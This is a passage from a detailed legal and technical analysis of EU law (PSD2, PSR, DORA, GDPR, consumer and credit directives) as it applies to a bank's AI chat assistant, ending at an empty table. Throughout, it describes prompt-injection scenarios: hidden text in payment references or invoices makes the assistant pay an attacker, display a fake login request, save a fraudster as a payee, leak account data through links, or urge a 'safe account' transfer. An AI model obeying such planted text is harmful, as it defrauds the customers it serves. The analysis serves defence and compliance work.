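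When the assistant only reads an account, authentication provides little protection against prompt injection, because all three variants begin with a real customer who has logged in correctly. The login proves who is asking the question but not who wrote the payment references in the model's context. Because of the 90-day limit, a customer who asks in December what they spent on their summer holiday may need to authenticate again before the software retrieves the July payments.

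Adding a payee calls for caution because an attack can have two stages. Hidden text in an invoice first causes the assistant to save the attacker's account under a supplier's name. Weeks later, the customer pays "the supplier" without checking the account number. If the assistant could also mark the payee as trusted, the later payment would not require a fingerprint. Dynamic linking covers only payments, so the law does not expressly require a code tied to the new account number when a payee is added, but a bank can use the same technique to create one.

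A list of trusted payees limits where an attacker can send money but not how much. Hidden text could still cause the assistant to pay the landlord €9,000 instead of €900, or to pay the same bill three times. A confirmation screen and a daily limit would prevent most of this with little inconvenience. The bank must still monitor these payments for fraud, since the exemption removes only the authentication requirement.

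Standing mandates fit the regulation only in part. One authentication at the start can cover a series of recurring payments, such as "Pay my landlord €900 on the first of each month." "Pay my electricity bill whenever it arrives, up to €150" does not count as a recurring payment because the amount changes, but the customer could add the electricity company to the trusted list, and the bank's software could enforce the €150 limit. "Buy the cheapest flight to Rome when it falls below €300" does not specify a payee, so unless the low-risk exemption applies, the assistant has to find the flight and then ask the customer to authenticate the payment.

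### What the approval screen stops

With an approval screen, the model's tool call in variant A creates only a draft, and the phone shows the customer a request to approve €900 to someone they have never heard of. If the customer refuses or closes the app, no code exists and the server sends nothing.

An attack is more likely to succeed if it occurs when the customer has actually asked to pay the landlord €900 and changes only the account number. The customer expects a screen showing €900 and may approve it out of habit. If the model also supplied the payee's name, that would look right too. For saved payees, the server should therefore take the name and account number from the bank's own records and let the model choose only which saved payee to use. The screen should show anyone else as a new payee.

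In variant C, the screen correctly shows €4,000 and the fraudster's account, and the customer approves both because the assistant advised it. The authentication has worked as intended, and the resulting code proves that the customer approved this payment, but not that the customer understood who would receive the money. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that European reports already describe fraudsters shifting from attacking the authentication to manipulating people into making payments.

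The bank can still make variant C harder to carry out. The approval screen can warn that the bank never asks customers to move money to a safe account, and the bank can prevent the model from commenting on that warning. Article 2 of the regulation requires fraud monitoring to take account of known fraud scenarios. This monitoring is easier here than in telephone fraud because the bank has a record of the conversation. A transfer to a new payee a few minutes after the assistant mentioned a threat to the account is a strong reason to pause the payment and call the customer.

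The coming PSR will add another obstacle by delaying increases to spending limits. The Portugal Brief reports that customers will be able to set a limit for each payment method, and that an increase made through an app or by phone will take effect after four hours by default. Switching off the delay will require the same wait. A customer with a €1,000 limit could not send €4,000 immediately, even if a message from the assistant persuaded them to try.

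### Checking the payee's name

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a euro transfer, a step called verification of payee. The customer's bank sends the name and number to the payee's bank, which reports a match, a close match or no match. The Bank of Portugal's service alone ran this check on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief.

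This check should show a mismatch if hidden text replaces the landlord's account number but keeps the landlord's name. The customer must receive the result before authorising the payment, so the approval screen is the natural place to show it. If the bank showed it in the chat, the model could produce text that dismisses the warning, such as a claim that landlords often use a company account.

The check is much weaker if the fraudster uses their own name or that of an accomplice. An invoice can give that person's name and account number, and the check will then return a match. In variant C, the assistant could tell the customer that the safe account is in the name of a bank employee. The check confirms who holds an account, but not whether the customer owes that person money or whether the person is honest.

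Customers may also proceed despite a mismatch. The PSR compromise text, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), confirms this right and adds that a bank should not refuse a payment solely because of the check's result. The assistant does not have to complete the payment, however, so after a mismatch the software can direct the customer to the ordinary payment screen instead. This matters most for payments that need no approval, because otherwise nobody would see the warning.

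### Can an agent pay without asking?

An assistant that asks before each payment fits the rules fairly well. Lawyers disagree more about "agentic payments", the industry's term for payments made by agents that choose what to buy and pay for it by themselves.

Osborne Clarke's view is that existing law permits these payments and that the remaining question is how to implement them. There is a good case for this view. PSD2 requires the payer's consent in the form agreed with the bank, and this consent can cover a series of payments. Standing orders already move money without the payer approving each payment. Authentication identifies the payer, and the agent only transmits the payer's order, much as a browser does. *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, describes several possible approaches within the existing framework. The customer can authenticate once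 when setting up the agent, give it a token (a digital credential that records the earlier authentication), or list trusted payees.

Osborne Clarke says the bank should be able to identify the agent, check that the customer's mandate covers the action, enforce limits on amounts and payees, and ask the customer again in unusual cases. The bank should also record who consented to what, which limits applied and what the agent did. Otherwise, it would find it hard to defend the payment in a dispute.

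The opposing view starts from an observation in Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) that no current UK or EU rule expressly covers authentication initiated by something other than a human. An agent cannot give a fingerprint, but tokens may get around that problem. Dynamic linking is harder to reconcile with an autonomous agent because it ties the authentication code to a specific amount and payee. A customer who authorises a flight below €300 has agreed to neither, so a code created that day cannot be tied to the airline the agent finds a week later. Freshfields also points out that agents can legitimately make many payments within seconds, a pattern that fraud monitoring usually treats as a sign of a compromised account.

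Prompt injection strengthens this objection. A token proves that the customer once gave the agent permission, and it remains valid after hidden text has changed the agent's goal. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultancy briefing, therefore recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap and a fresh confirmation from the customer. If the bank's own server enforces the cap, a hijacked agent cannot exceed it, even though it will ignore the limits of its permission.

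The existing rules seem adequate where the customer has approved the payee and amount in advance, or where the payment clearly falls within an exemption. They do not fit an agent that chooses the payee itself and pays more than the exemptions allow. Having to approve such purchases is less convenient for customers, and Solicitors Journal warns that confirming every step would remove much of an agent's benefit. But an agent can still search and compare, then ask for one fingerprint at the end. For most purchases, stopping variant A justifies that small inconvenience.

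If an outside company supplies the agent, the customer's agreement with that company or with a shop may not be enough to establish consent. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* explains that the payer and the payer's own bank must agree on the form of consent. The bank in the running example avoids this problem because it supplies the assistant and writes the account terms. Those terms should specify which act counts as consent, preferably the tap on the approval screen rather than a sentence in the chat.

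### What the PSR and the new standards will change

The PSR closes one possible way around authentication. In a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), a merchant triggers a payment under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription, and the customer authenticates only when setting it up. Agent companies might try to label their purchases as MITs. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the text adopted by the Council in October does not allow this. A customer who tells an agent to buy something has, as the payer, triggered the payment. The customer must also give the mandate to the merchant, whereas an agent's mandate usually goes to the agent. MITs are exempt from authentication only when made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

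A standing mandate given directly to the merchant would still work, but setting it up would require authentication if the customer does so remotely and the bank is involved. PSD2 does not define merchant-initiated transactions, so the PSR makes this part of the law clearer, though mainly for purchases from merchants. The exception does not help a bank's own assistant that sends transfers from the customer's account, because the assistant acts on the payer's side.

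The PSR will also make a completed authentication less conclusive. *The monitoring you have to prove* (Berryman, 2026), an essay on card payments, explains that the bank would also have to show that its fraud monitoring ran, or refund the payment. The Council's text expects a bank that suspects fraud to contact the payer, although being unusual does not by itself make a payment suspicious. Instant transfers leave no time for this because the money must arrive within ten seconds. The bank then has to decide from its monitoring and other available information, so any signals from the chat must reach the monitoring system before the customer presses "approve".

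Under the Council's text, a technical provider that supplies and verifies elements of authentication will need an outsourcing agreement with the bank. If it fails to support strong authentication, it will be liable only for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the transaction. These rules could apply to a phone maker or a company that makes AI agents if it checks fingerprints for a bank, but they do not determine whether an agent may choose the payee.

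That question may depend on new technical standards that the EBA must draft under the PSR. As of early December 2026, no published draft appears to settle it. The British regulator has announced more specific plans for a framework that will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The framework will not bind banks in the EU, where the 2018 exemptions still determine which payments an assistant can make without asking the customer to authenticate.

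## What the assistant may tell customers

Correct authentication does not protect a customer who chose a product because of a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a one-year deposit pays 3.5% when it actually pays 2.5%. The customer deposits €20,000, expecting €700 in interest, and receives €500. Language models sometimes make such errors even when no attacker is involved. EU consumer law determines whether the bank misled the customer, but national contract law largely determines whether it owes the missing €200.

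### Misleading statements and omissions

Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices covers what a business tells consumers before, during and after a sale. Under Article 6, a statement is misleading if it gives false information about, for example, a product's price or main characteristics and is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An assistant that misquotes the interest rate on a deposit almost certainly makes a misleading statement, since the rate is usually the main reason to choose one deposit over another.

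A bank cannot defend a misleading statement on the ground that it was unintentional, affected only one person or was made with due care. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a Hungarian cable company had engaged in a misleading practice by giving a single customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The company had not meant to mislead, and the customer could have found the right date elsewhere. In a 2013 case, a travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it, relying on contracts that the hotels then broke. The Court held that a misleading statement is unfair even if the business acted with professional diligence. A bank that blamed its model provider when its assistant quoted a wrong rate would be in much the same position as the agency.

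Article 7 covers omissions of material information that the average consumer needs. An assistant that correctly quotes a 2.5% interest rate may still mislead if it omits that the customer cannot withdraw the money for a year. Short chat answers make such omissions likely. The directive takes into account the limited space in some media, but a banking app can easily show the main conditions under the answer.

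Article 5 also prohibits practices that breach professional diligence and materially distort consumers' behaviour. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from the business. This general rule matters most where a statement is hard to attribute to the bank.

### Court decisions on chatbot statements

The most detailed European decision came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, in May 2026. It concerned the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. The chatbot had described the company's two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, has published the judgment.

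Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material. The court still treated the answers as the company's own conduct, because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. The court saw evidence of this influence in how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after a complaint, using a new instruction and a keyword filter. It also held that the chatbot was not a third party.

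Aesthetify's quick repair did not prevent an injunction. German courts presume that a business will repeat a breach unless it signs an undertaking backed by a penalty, and Aesthetify had refused to sign one. Each culpable repetition can now cost it up to €250,000. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary, points out that operators will often learn of a breach only from the faulty answer itself and advises them to act swiftly.

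The judgment is not final. According to the law firm CMS, the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question of attribution was new.

A Munich court reached a similar result in 2026 on the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges considered such a summary a self-contained statement and ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims. Google said it would appeal. A bank's position is probably weaker than Google's, because the bank uses the assistant to inform its own customers about its own products.

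The best-known foreign case is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), decided by a Canadian small-claims tribunal. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but linked to a page that stated the opposite. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

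DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for chatbot statements. This fits the Hamm injunction, which did not require a finding of fault. Strict liability is less certain for damages, which in many countries require at least negligence, and the Canadian tribunal based its award on negligence. None of these decisions binds a court hearing a case against a bank elsewhere in the EU.

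### Statements planted by an outsider

The Hamm case involved an ordinary error, so the court did not have to consider prompt injection. It left open whether an operator is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions. In variants B and C the customer asks an innocent question, but a bank might argue by analogy that the stranger provoked the answer.

A stronger argument for the bank is that a commercial practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying the trader's product. Advice to move €4,000 to a fraudster's account does not promote anything the bank sells. But the customer receives the advice in the bank's app while using its account service. The Hamm court's reasoning about control also counts against the bank, because the bank decides what text the model receives and which links its answers may contain.

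Even if a court treated the message as the fraudster's act, the bank could be responsible for its own lack of care. The Hamm court reasoned in the alternative that, under German law, a business whose activity creates a serious danger that third parties will harm consumers' protected interests must limit that danger as far as it reasonably can. What is reasonable depends on the size of the risk, the importance of the interest, the business's economic benefit and the effort involved. Applying the EU standard of professional diligence involves much the same question.

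This approach seems to fit variants B and C better than full attribution does, because a fraudster is a separate person with their own aims. It would also benefit a bank that had tested its assistant and blocked outside links. False product information is different. If hidden text in an uploaded document caused the assistant to quote 3.5% for the bank's own deposit, the answer would promote the bank's product, so a court would have good reason to treat it like any other wrong quote.

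### What a disclaimer can achieve

Many chatbots display a warning such as "the assistant may make mistakes". Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair contract terms applies only to contract terms, and a bare warning on the chat screen may not be one. The directive does apply to a clause in the account conditions saying that the bank accepts no liability for the assistant's answers.

A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including two that resemble this exclusion. One inappropriately limits consumers' rights when a business performs badly, and the other limits the business's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. A program is not an agent in the legal sense, but the effect on the customer is similar. Under the exclusion, the bank saves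 staff costs when customers rely on the assistant, and customers bear the losses from its errors.

A court would therefore probably reject a blanket exclusion. The term would not bind the customer, and under the Court of Justice's case law the national court generally cannot replace it with a milder version. A court is more likely to uphold a narrower term, such as one stating that the rate on the confirmation screen prevails over a rate given in the chat. The term would have to be in plain language, and the bank would have to show the screen before the customer commits.

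The German cases suggest that warnings also give a bank limited protection against a claim that it misled someone. Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The Hamm court found no evidence that people generally check. It thought that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they consider machines less likely to make mistakes than people. However, Aesthetify was relying on general knowledge, not on a warning next to the answer.

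The Munich ruling does not settle whether disclaimers are sufficient protection either. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* interprets it as a challenge to the idea that they are. But Connor reports a finding that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable, which leaves open whether a clear warning would have helped. "Check this rate on the next screen" beside the quoted figure would be more useful to a customer than a general warning at the top of every chat.

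### Explanations and the right to reach a person

*Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (European Parliament and Council, 2023) adds rules to the Consumer Rights Directive for financial services sold at a distance, including through an app. Where an EU law on a particular product has its own rules on information, withdrawal or explanations, those apply instead. Few such rules exist for an ordinary fixed-rate deposit, so the Consumer Rights Directive covers most of the deposit example.

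The rules apply to new contracts, not to later transactions under them, such as paying money into an existing account. A fixed-term deposit with its own rate and duration is probably a new contract, even if the customer has been with the bank for years.

Before the customer is bound by the contract, the bank must provide the required information on a durable medium, such as a PDF the customer can save. This information includes the main characteristics of the service and the right of withdrawal. Article 16d also requires the bank to explain the contract's essential features and its specific effects on the customer, so that the customer can assess whether it suits their needs and finances. According to the recitals, repeating the standard information may not be enough.

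An assistant may give these explanations and, unlike a leaflet, can answer follow-up questions. But the bank has the burden of proving that it gave adequate explanations, so it would need a record of the conversation and of the documents the customer saw.

When a bank uses online tools, the customer has a right to human intervention before entering into a contract, in the same language as the required information. The recitals mention chatbots and describe this help as free and available during business hours. Once the contract is in place, the right applies only "in justified cases", such as a renewal or major difficulties. A customer who asks whether a login request in the chat is genuine, as in variant B, should qualify.

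The model should not control how customers reach a member of staff. Hidden text could cause it to display a fraudster's phone number or to claim that no staff are available. A fixed button in the app, operated by ordinary software, avoids both problems.

Two further rules affect the design of the app:

- Article 16e prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate customers or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. An assistant that repeatedly urged customers to reconsider closing an account could breach it, even if nobody at the bank had intended that behaviour.
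- Article 11a requires a prominent withdrawal function throughout the withdrawal period. Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* explains that withdrawing should be at least as easy as concluding the contract, so a bank should not require customers to ask the assistant first.

Member States had to transpose the directive by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2673*, 2023). Many were late, and on 30 January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 21 states over this directive and 23 over the one on consumer credit (Law Society Gazette, *EU unveils latest infringement package*, 2026). A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private bank, so a customer in a state that has not transposed it may be unable to enforce the new rights against the bank. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as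 far as possible.

### Loans and automated credit decisions

The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. An assistant that discusses one of these loans must explain, among other things, what happens if the customer misses payments. The directive also requires credit advertising to warn that borrowing money costs money. The assistant may need to give this warning in the chat if it proposes a loan to a customer who has only asked about their balance.

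The stricter rules concern the assistant that pre-screens loan applicants. Under Article 18, when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. This includes:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
- the opportunity to express their own view
- a review of the assessment and the decision

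The bank must also tell applicants without delay that they have been rejected and, if it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment. "We cannot offer you a loan at the moment" is therefore not enough as a final message. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, the right to a human assessment already applies wherever national law has implemented the directive.

A language model is a poor source for the explanation because it can give a rejected applicant a plausible reason that has little to do with how the score was produced. The bank should take the reasons from the factors recorded in the assessment and use the model, at most, to put them into plain language. The employee who reviews the decision also needs access to those factors and the authority to change the result.

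The general right to reach a person before signing a contract does not appear to cover consumer loans, because credit law has its own rules on explanations. A loan applicant can challenge an automated assessment but may have no EU right to discuss the loan with an employee before signing. Offering the same human contact for every product is simpler for a bank than having its software work out which directive applies.

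The new credit rules have applied since 20 November 2026 in some EU countries, but not all. Service Public's *Consumer credit* (2025), a French government page updated in November 2026, confirms that date for France, as do Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) for Austria and CMS's *New European rules on consumer credit transposed into Belgian law* for Belgium, with some exceptions. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) lists implementation in Spain and Portugal as still incomplete and describes an adaptation period in Italy. Loans agreed before 20 November 2026 mostly remain under the old rules, so one assistant may have to explain different rights to two customers with similar loans.

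### Where product information becomes investment advice

Directive 2014/65/EU (MiFID II), which governs investment services, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments, such as shares or funds. A recommendation is personal if the bank presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. Recommendations issued only to the public are not personal. An ordinary deposit is not a financial instrument, so recommending the 2.5% deposit, however strongly, is not investment advice.

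| The assistant's answer | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| "This fund charges 0.4% a year and invests in European bonds." | Information |
| "These are our five bond funds, in order of cost." | Information, if the customer chose the criteria |
| "Customers with savings like yours often choose this fund." | Probably advice, because it implies that the fund suits this customer |
| "You want to buy a flat in three years, so put €10,000 into this fund." | Advice |

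An assistant can easily move from giving general information to giving personal advice within one conversation, because it has the customer's balance and spending in its context and customers naturally ask, "What would you do?" A disclaimer that the answer is not advice would help little, because whether it counts as advice depends on what the assistant recommends.

If the assistant's answer is investment advice, the bank must first assess whether the investment is suitable. To do so, it needs information about the customer's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including tolerance for risk. Transaction data do not include all of this. The bank must also give the customer a statement explaining why the recommendation is suitable. A general customer-service assistant will rarely meet these conditions, so the bank should block it from making personal recommendations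 and refer such questions to a qualified adviser or a separate tool designed to meet them.

ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the provision of retail investment services* (2024) applies MiFID II to banks as well as investment firms. ESMA expects firms to tell clients when they use chatbots, which the AI Act now also requires. It expects information about investments from AI to be as good as information from competent staff. Firms should check the accuracy of the information the system uses beforehand and review its answers often enough afterwards. They should also keep records of how they use AI and of related complaints. Reviewing the answers matters more than checking the information the system uses, because a model can misstate a fee even when that information is correct.

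ESMA described its statement as initial guidance. In November 2025, the *Report on the impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* by the European Parliament's economic committee noted that language models can invent facts even when trained on good data. The committee asked the Commission for practical guidance on applying existing financial law to AI.

### When the bank must honour a wrong rate

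Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive makes the information given before a sale part of the contract for most goods and services sold at a distance, but it does not apply to financial services. If a bank's assistant quotes 3.5% on a deposit, whether the bank owes that rate therefore depends on national contract law and on what the customer saw before agreeing.

The customer's case is strongest if the assistant itself opened the deposit. If the customer replied "yes, open it" and saw no other rate, a court would probably find a contract at 3.5%. The customer had no reason to suspect an error of one percentage point, as they would have had if the assistant had quoted 35%.

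The bank may try to cancel such a contract because of its mistake. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop that a software fault had priced at €245 instead of €2,650. The bank could argue that its product records contained 2.5% and that the model altered the figure before it reached the customer. The customer could answer that the bank had chosen a system known to produce such errors. It is unclear which argument would prevail. Under German law the bank would also have to act promptly after discovering the mistake and compensate the customer for any loss from relying on the quote.

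If the customer instead approved a screen that clearly showed 2.5%, that is probably the contract rate. The earlier quote can still be a misleading practice, because it attracted the customer to the deposit. Any compensation would usually depend on what the customer would otherwise have done. If another bank offered 3%, the customer lost €100. If no bank paid more than 2.5%, the customer lost nothing, despite having expected €200 more.

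Customers who notice the error can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The bank must return the €20,000 within 30 days of receiving the notice. The directive does not specify whether the bank owes interest for this period. A customer who withdrew on the last day and then waited the full 30 days could lose 44 days' interest, or about €72 at 3%.

| What happened | Probable legal result | Customer's gain over the year |
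|---|---|---|
| The assistant opened the deposit and showed only 3.5% | Contract at 3.5%, unless the bank can cancel for mistake | €700 |
| The screen showed 2.5%; another bank offered 3% | Contract at 2.5%, with possible compensation of €100 | Up to €600 |
| The screen showed 2.5%; no bank offered more | Contract at 2.5%, with no measurable loss | €500 |
| The customer withdrew and moved the money to a 3% deposit | Refund of the €20,000 | At least about €528 |

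For one customer, paying the €200 will usually cost the bank less than a dispute. But the assistant may have given the same answer to many people, and 1,000 similar deposits would bring the total to €200,000. The bank should search its logs for other wrong quotes as soon as it receives the first complaint. It can prevent most wrong quotes by having ordinary software insert the current rate from the product records, so that the model never writes the number.

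## Reporting an incident and preserving the evidence

When an assistant quotes a wrong interest rate, the bank mainly has to deal with its customers. After an attack, the bank must also report to several authorities, one of them within hours. It also needs records of the attack, which it can easily destroy while repairing its systems.

Suppose variant B, the fake request to log in again, reaches many customers at once. On Tuesday 8 December 2026, the stranger starts sending one-cent transfers with hidden text, and the first fake requests appear that evening. Early on Thursday, two customers ask the call centre why the assistant wanted their password. At 09:00 the security team finds the fake link in the assistant's answers. By noon it knows that 1,200 customers in two Member States saw the request and that 40 of them lost €4,000 each, or €160,000 in total. About 300,000 customers use the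 assistant.

The bank first has to stop the losses. It saves the assistant's current instructions and settings, which should take minutes, and disconnects the assistant from transaction data. It then blocks the stolen credentials, ends open sessions and tries to stop payments that have not yet gone out. Article 17 of DORA requires the bank to have already assigned roles for this, planned how to notify customers, and set up a procedure for informing senior management and the board of major incidents.

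### Is a manipulated answer an ICT incident?

The bank might argue that it has nothing to report under DORA because nobody broke into its systems. The assistant read a payment reference, as its developers intended, and customers typed their own passwords into a stranger's website.

However, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the official text of DORA, defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of the bank's network and information systems. The incident must also harm the bank's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. The definition does not mention a break-in. DORA takes its definition of security from the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which defines it as a system's ability to resist events that compromise data or services.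 An assistant that presents a stranger's message as the bank's own has failed to resist such an event.

Phishing aimed at customers is the closest comparison. In the EBA's *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident*, BaFin asked whether phishing that targets customers in their "private sphere" compromises a bank's systems. GRC Report's *EU Clarifies When Phishing Triggers DORA Incident Reporting* summarises the answer as saying that phishing that affects only customers remains primarily a fraud and consumer protection issue, and that DORA applies once it affects the firm's own operations. A fake email to a customer's private address would usually fall outside DORA. In variant B, however, the bank's own software produced the fake message, which is a good reason to treat it as an incident.

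Article 23 of DORA further weakens the bank's argument by extending the reporting rules to payment-related incidents at banks, "whether ICT-related or not". Harm to payment data or payment services is enough, even if nothing compromised the security of a system. Since the thieves used the stolen credentials to make 40 payments, the bank would struggle to show that the incident falls outside both definitions. A wrong answer about a deposit rate, with no attacker involved, would probably meet neither definition.

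### Is the incident major?

The bank has to report only major incidents. DORA defines these as incidents with a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions or, for payment-related incidents, on payment services. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* turns this definition into a two-part test.

The incident must first affect critical services. It does so if it affects systems that support a critical or important function, affects a financial service that requires authorisation, or involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems. Any one of these is enough, according to Vixio's *EBA Issues Last-Minute DORA Q&As*. The assistant in variant B only reads accounts, so it may not support a critical function. But the attack led to unauthorised payments, and payment services require authorisation.

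The incident must then either involve malicious access that may result in data losses or meet at least two of the other thresholds.

| Criterion | Threshold | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000; more than 10% of an average day's transactions by number or value; more than 30% of financial counterparts; or any client important to the bank's business objectives or to the market | No: 1,200 clients are 0.4% of users |
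| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, probable failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients | Yes, once several victims complain |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime for services that support critical or important functions | Yes: the fake requests began on Tuesday |
| Geographical spread | Impact in at least two Member States | Yes |
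| Data losses | Harm to data that impairs business objectives or compliance, or malicious access that may result in data losses | Probably |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 | Probably |

Variant B is therefore a major incident even if the bank disputes some of these entries. The incident's duration is counted from its first trace in the logs, so an attack that nobody notices for a day has already passed the duration threshold when the bank discovers it.

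The economic figure includes stolen money for which the bank is liable, compensation, extra staff costs, and fees for lawyers and forensic specialists. The bank leaves out the cost of later improvements to the assistant, but it may not deduct money it recovers. If it had to refund 26 of the 40 customers, the refunds alone would exceed €100,000.

The bank's response can also change the client count, which includes everyone who cannot use the service during the incident. Read literally, this would include all 300,000 users if the bank switched off the whole assistant. Disconnecting only the transaction data may keep the count lower, but that is no reason to leave a compromised assistant running.

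It is less clear whether a thief who logs in with a customer's password has gained unauthorised access to the bank's systems. If so, one stolen password could count as a major incident, which is hard to reconcile with the EBA's answer on phishing. The question would matter if variant B had reached only one customer.

A single case of variant A, with a loss of €900, would probably not be a major incident. But repeated incidents count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most banks must check for this every month, so they should record the cause of each prompt injection as well as the amount lost. If a bank finds the hidden text before any customer sees it, the text may count as a "significant cyber threat", which the bank can report voluntarily. A report could help other banks, because the same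 text might work on their assistants.

### Three reports to the supervisor

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires the bank to send an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. In the example, the bank classifies the incident at 13:00 on Thursday, so the notification is due by 17:00. The bank sends it at 16:00.

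The notification describes the incident, how the bank discovered it, which thresholds it meets and which Member States it affects. The bank can later reclassify the incident as non-major, so doubt about one threshold is a poor reason to delay the notification. If the bank needs more than 24 hours to classify an incident, it has four hours from the classification to submit the notification. The notification also gives the time of detection, so a supervisor may well ask why the classification took so long.

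The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. For this bank, the deadline is 16:00 on Sunday. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some other financial firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks may do so only for the final report. The intermediate report covers the attacker's techniques, the business processes affected, the effect on clients' finances and the temporary measures taken. The bank must update it without undue delay, and in any case once normal operations resume.

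The final report is due one month after the intermediate report or its latest update. It gives the root causes, the costs and any money recovered. "A stranger sent hidden text" would be an incomplete description of the root cause, because the text was harmless until the bank's software passed it to a model and the app displayed the resulting link.

A separate regulation, (EU) 2025/302, sets the standard forms for reporting incidents, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). The bank reports to its own supervisor even though it has victims in two countries, and the authorities share the details without anonymising them. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* dates the first EU report on these incidents to 3 June 2026. According to Finance Magnates' *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*, the EU report covers 3,383 major incidents, of which about a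 third had cross-border effects and about 10% were related to cybersecurity. Supervisors have therefore seen far more system failures than attacks.

### Notices to customers and the data protection authority

If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, Article 19 of DORA requires the bank to tell them about the incident and the bank's countermeasures without undue delay. The article sets no deadline in hours. The bank should contact all 1,200 customers on Thursday, because some may have entered their credentials but not yet lost money. The message should describe the fake request and give a safe way to reach a member of staff. It should not come from the assistant or contain a link.

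Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the trigger is instead a personal data breach, meaning a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The thieves could see the balances and transactions of the 40 customers whose accounts they entered, so the bank has had a personal data breach. Customers who saw the request but ignored it may have lost no data. The bank should still check the links, because hidden text can cause a model to put account details into a web address. If the app then loads that address automatically, for example to show a preview, the attacker receives the details even if the customer never clicks the link.

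Article 33 requires the bank to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The bank can send missing details later. The 72 hours began at 09:00 on Thursday, so they end seven hours before the intermediate DORA report is due. If the bank operates in several Member States, it generally notifies the authority where it has its main establishment. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, adopted a common notification template in June 2026 and consulted on it until August, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

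Under Article 34, the bank must also inform customers directly if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. This clearly applies to the 40 victims and anyone else who entered credentials. One message can satisfy both laws if it also explains the likely consequences and names a contact for data protection questions.

### Fraud statistics and the AI Act

PSD2 requires banks to send fraud statistics to their supervisor at least once a year, and EBA guidelines call for figures every six months. In these statistics, the 40 payments in variant B fall under payment orders issued by a fraudster, and variant C falls under payments that a fraudster manipulated the payer into making. Variant A has no obvious category because the bank's own assistant issued the order.

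These thefts also raise the fraud rate on which the bank's exemption for low-risk payments depends. The limit for transfers of up to €500 is 0.005%, so a bank with €3.2 billion of these transfers reaches it with €160,000 in losses. A bank that exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption at the €500 level.

The AI Act requires no incident report for variant B because the assistant is not high-risk. From December 2027, Article 73 will require the bank, as provider of the loan assistant, to report a serious incident once it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and the AI system, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. A provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law has to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. DORA is probably such a law.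 Hidden text that made the assistant reject applicants of one nationality could therefore require a report, while a purely financial loss probably would not.

### One timeline

| When | What is due | Basis |
|---|---|---|
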